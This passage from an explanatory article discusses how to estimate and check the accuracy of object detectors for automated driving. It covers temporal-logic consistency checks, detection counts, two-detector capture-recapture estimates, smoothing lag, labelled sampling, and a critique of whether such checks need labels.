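Box stability more than halves the baseline's error for vehicles, while four of the five competing methods do worse than the baseline. For pedestrians, its lead over the best confidence-based method is small, and some individual errors are large. On the pedestrian dataset CityPersons, for example, the true mAP is 11.8% and the estimate is off by 6.3 points.

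Yang and colleagues also report a coefficient of determination (R²) above 0.94, so the line accounts for over 94% of the variation in mAP. That figure comes from altered versions of a few datasets, so the errors on unseen datasets are a better guide to how the method would work in a new city.

An estimate with an error of 2.25 points can reveal a serious loss of accuracy there, but it is too imprecise for choosing between similar detectors. If two detectors' estimates have independent errors of that size, the difference between them has an error of about 3.2 points. A new detector may also need its own fitted line, but the labelled datasets for fitting it can be public, so the engineer doesn't have to label the new video.

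An engineer could test violation rates in the same way by adding blur, fog and darkness to labelled videos, recording mAP and violations per tracked object, fitting a line to the results, and testing that line on videos from another source. Nobody seems to have published such a test for TQTL or STPL checks. A straight line would probably fit badly if the videos ranged from very easy to very hard, because flicker first rises and then falls as detection improves.

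Other methods use the network's internal activity. *Per-Frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection* (Rahman, 2021) predicts each frame's mAP from this activity. *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* studies which layers of a 3D detector best reveal its errors, and finds that the earlier layers help. Such methods could flag a bad frame even when its tracks violate none of the conditions.

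### Errors that violate nothing

Suppose a video shows ten road users, including one bus, all in clear view for 100 frames. The table compares five imaginary detectors on this video. Apart from the stated error, each detector finds and classifies every road user correctly.

| Detector's error | Violations | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports nothing | 0 | 0% | – |
| Never finds four distant pedestrians | 0 | 60% | 100% |
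| Always calls the bus a truck | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Reports a person on a poster in every frame | 0 | 100% | 91% |
| Misses each road user in five separate frames | 50 | 95% | 100% |

The last detector is arguably the best of the five for most purposes, and it is the only one with any violations.

Counting detections exposes the first detector immediately, and it also guards against formulas that pass without testing anything. Counts can reveal a partial failure too. If a junction camera usually records 300 pedestrians between 8 and 9 a.m. and one day records 40, the detector may have failed, or it may be a public holiday. But counts miss errors that cancel out, such as ten missed pedestrians and ten phantoms.

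A second detector can find some of the objects that the first one never detects. It can even give an estimate of how many objects both of them missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals:

estimated total = number found by A × number found by B / number found by both

Suppose there are 100 pedestrians and two detectors independently find 90 each. They have 81 in common, so the estimate is 90 × 90 / 81 = 100. Together they find only 99, so the estimate correctly includes the one that both missed.

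If there are also 25 pedestrians in dark clothes whom neither detector can find, all the counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 100, but the true number is 125. Detectors trained on similar images tend to miss the same people, so the estimate will usually be too low. Lidar is a better second source for people in dark clothes because it doesn't rely on street lighting, but it has other weaknesses, such as recording few points on distant objects.

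A second detector can assign the bus a different class, but that doesn't show which class is right. A person can settle the question by labelling one frame, because the first detector assigns the same class in all 100 frames of the track. Checking 100 such tracks takes 100 labels instead of 10,000.

The right tracks to label are hard to find. If one road user in a hundred is a bus, a random sample of 300 tracks contains about three buses, and there is a 5% chance that it contains none. Sampling more tracks that the detector classifies as buses would not help either, because it classified this bus as a truck. The engineer has to sample every class that the detector might confuse with a bus.

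The person on the poster is harder to expose. A second detector will probably report a person too, because the picture looks like one. Lidar records a solid surface there, so the detection would pass the condition, mentioned by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point. Estimating the figure's real height from the measured distance and the height of the box would expose a four-metre figure on a billboard, but not a life-size one at a bus stop. If the vehicle drives the route often, the program can look for people who stand in exactly the same place every day.

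Smoothing can remove violations while making the boxes less accurate. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 50 pixels wide and moves 10 pixels per frame, and the software reports its average position over the last five frames. If the errors in each frame are independent, the random jumps between frames become five times smaller. But the average position is where the pedestrian was two frames ago, so the reported box is 20 pixels behind. The reported and true boxes share 30 pixels of width and together cover 70, so their overlap is 0.43. At the usual threshold of 0.5, every detection in this track counts as wrong.

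Violations remain visible in the raw detections, and the engineer can measure how far the smoothed boxes lag behind those detections in the direction of movement. If a network with its own memory outputs only the final boxes, there are no raw detections to check for violations or compare with the boxes, so the lag has to be measured against labels or another sensor.

A labelled random sample can reveal all five kinds of error if annotators search the whole image, but it is limited by its size and by the annotators' mistakes. If 300 independently sampled objects contain no errors, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. An error that affects one object in a thousand could easily be absent from the sample, even if it occurs many times a day across a fleet.

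### Whether someone must label the critical objects first

Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, criticize TQTL because its users must label each scenario with the critical objects that need to be detected. If so, the checks would lose their main advantage, which is that they work without labels. An earlier preprint, *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2022), calls it impractical to express object detection in urban driving in temporal logic. It compares the task with recognizing handwritten digits, where nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels make a digit.

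The claim about labelling is wrong for the checks described so far. A formula that begins "for every object" applies to whatever the detector reports, so nobody has to name an object in advance. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* notes that its SqueezeDet requirement, which covers all the objects in a frame, would not need ground truth. The point about digits doesn't apply either, because these checks state what correct tracks have in common, which is much easier than defining what a pedestrian looks like.

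But the objection holds for missed objects. We can check that every detected pedestrian stays detected without labels, but we need labels to check that every pedestrian within 20 metres is detected, because the formula has to refer to people who may be absent from the detector's output. Hekmatnejad and colleagues claim only that sanity checks work without ground truth "in some cases". Their logic can also combine detections with ground truth in one recording, and a formula can then limit how often the two differ.

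A small amount of labelling can go a long way here. Mallick and colleagues chose clips in which they knew that a pedestrian crossed the road. That is one label per clip, and it is enough to justify a second requirement:

◇ ∃id. C(id) = pedestrian

This requires the detector to report a pedestrian at some point in the clip, so a detector that reports nothing would fail. A detector that reports only someone else on the pavement would still pass. To exclude that case, someone would have to mark roughly where and when the pedestrian crosses, which is close to the labelling that Badithela and colleagues describe.

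Their own method also needs labels. It uses labelled nuScenes images to count how often the detector YOLOv3 confuses one situation with another at each distance. From these counts it calculates the probability that a car will satisfy a safety requirement, such as stopping before a crosswalk when a pedestrian is there. It considers only what matters to the car's decision. If five people are waiting 20 metres ahead, the car has to stop whether the detector finds all five or only three. A check for vanishing objects would give the two missed people the same weight as a missed lone pedestrian.

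However, the calculation assumes that the detector's result at each time step doesn't depend on the previous one. Real misses persist, which made five misses in a row about 20,000 times more common in the earlier example of a detector that misses 5% of frames. An existence check records how long gaps last, even in unlabelled video. An engineer could use those lengths to make the chance of a miss depend on whether the detector also missed the pedestrian in the previous frame. These gaps come only from pedestrians whom the detector found at least once, so the chance of never finding someone would still have to come from labelled images.
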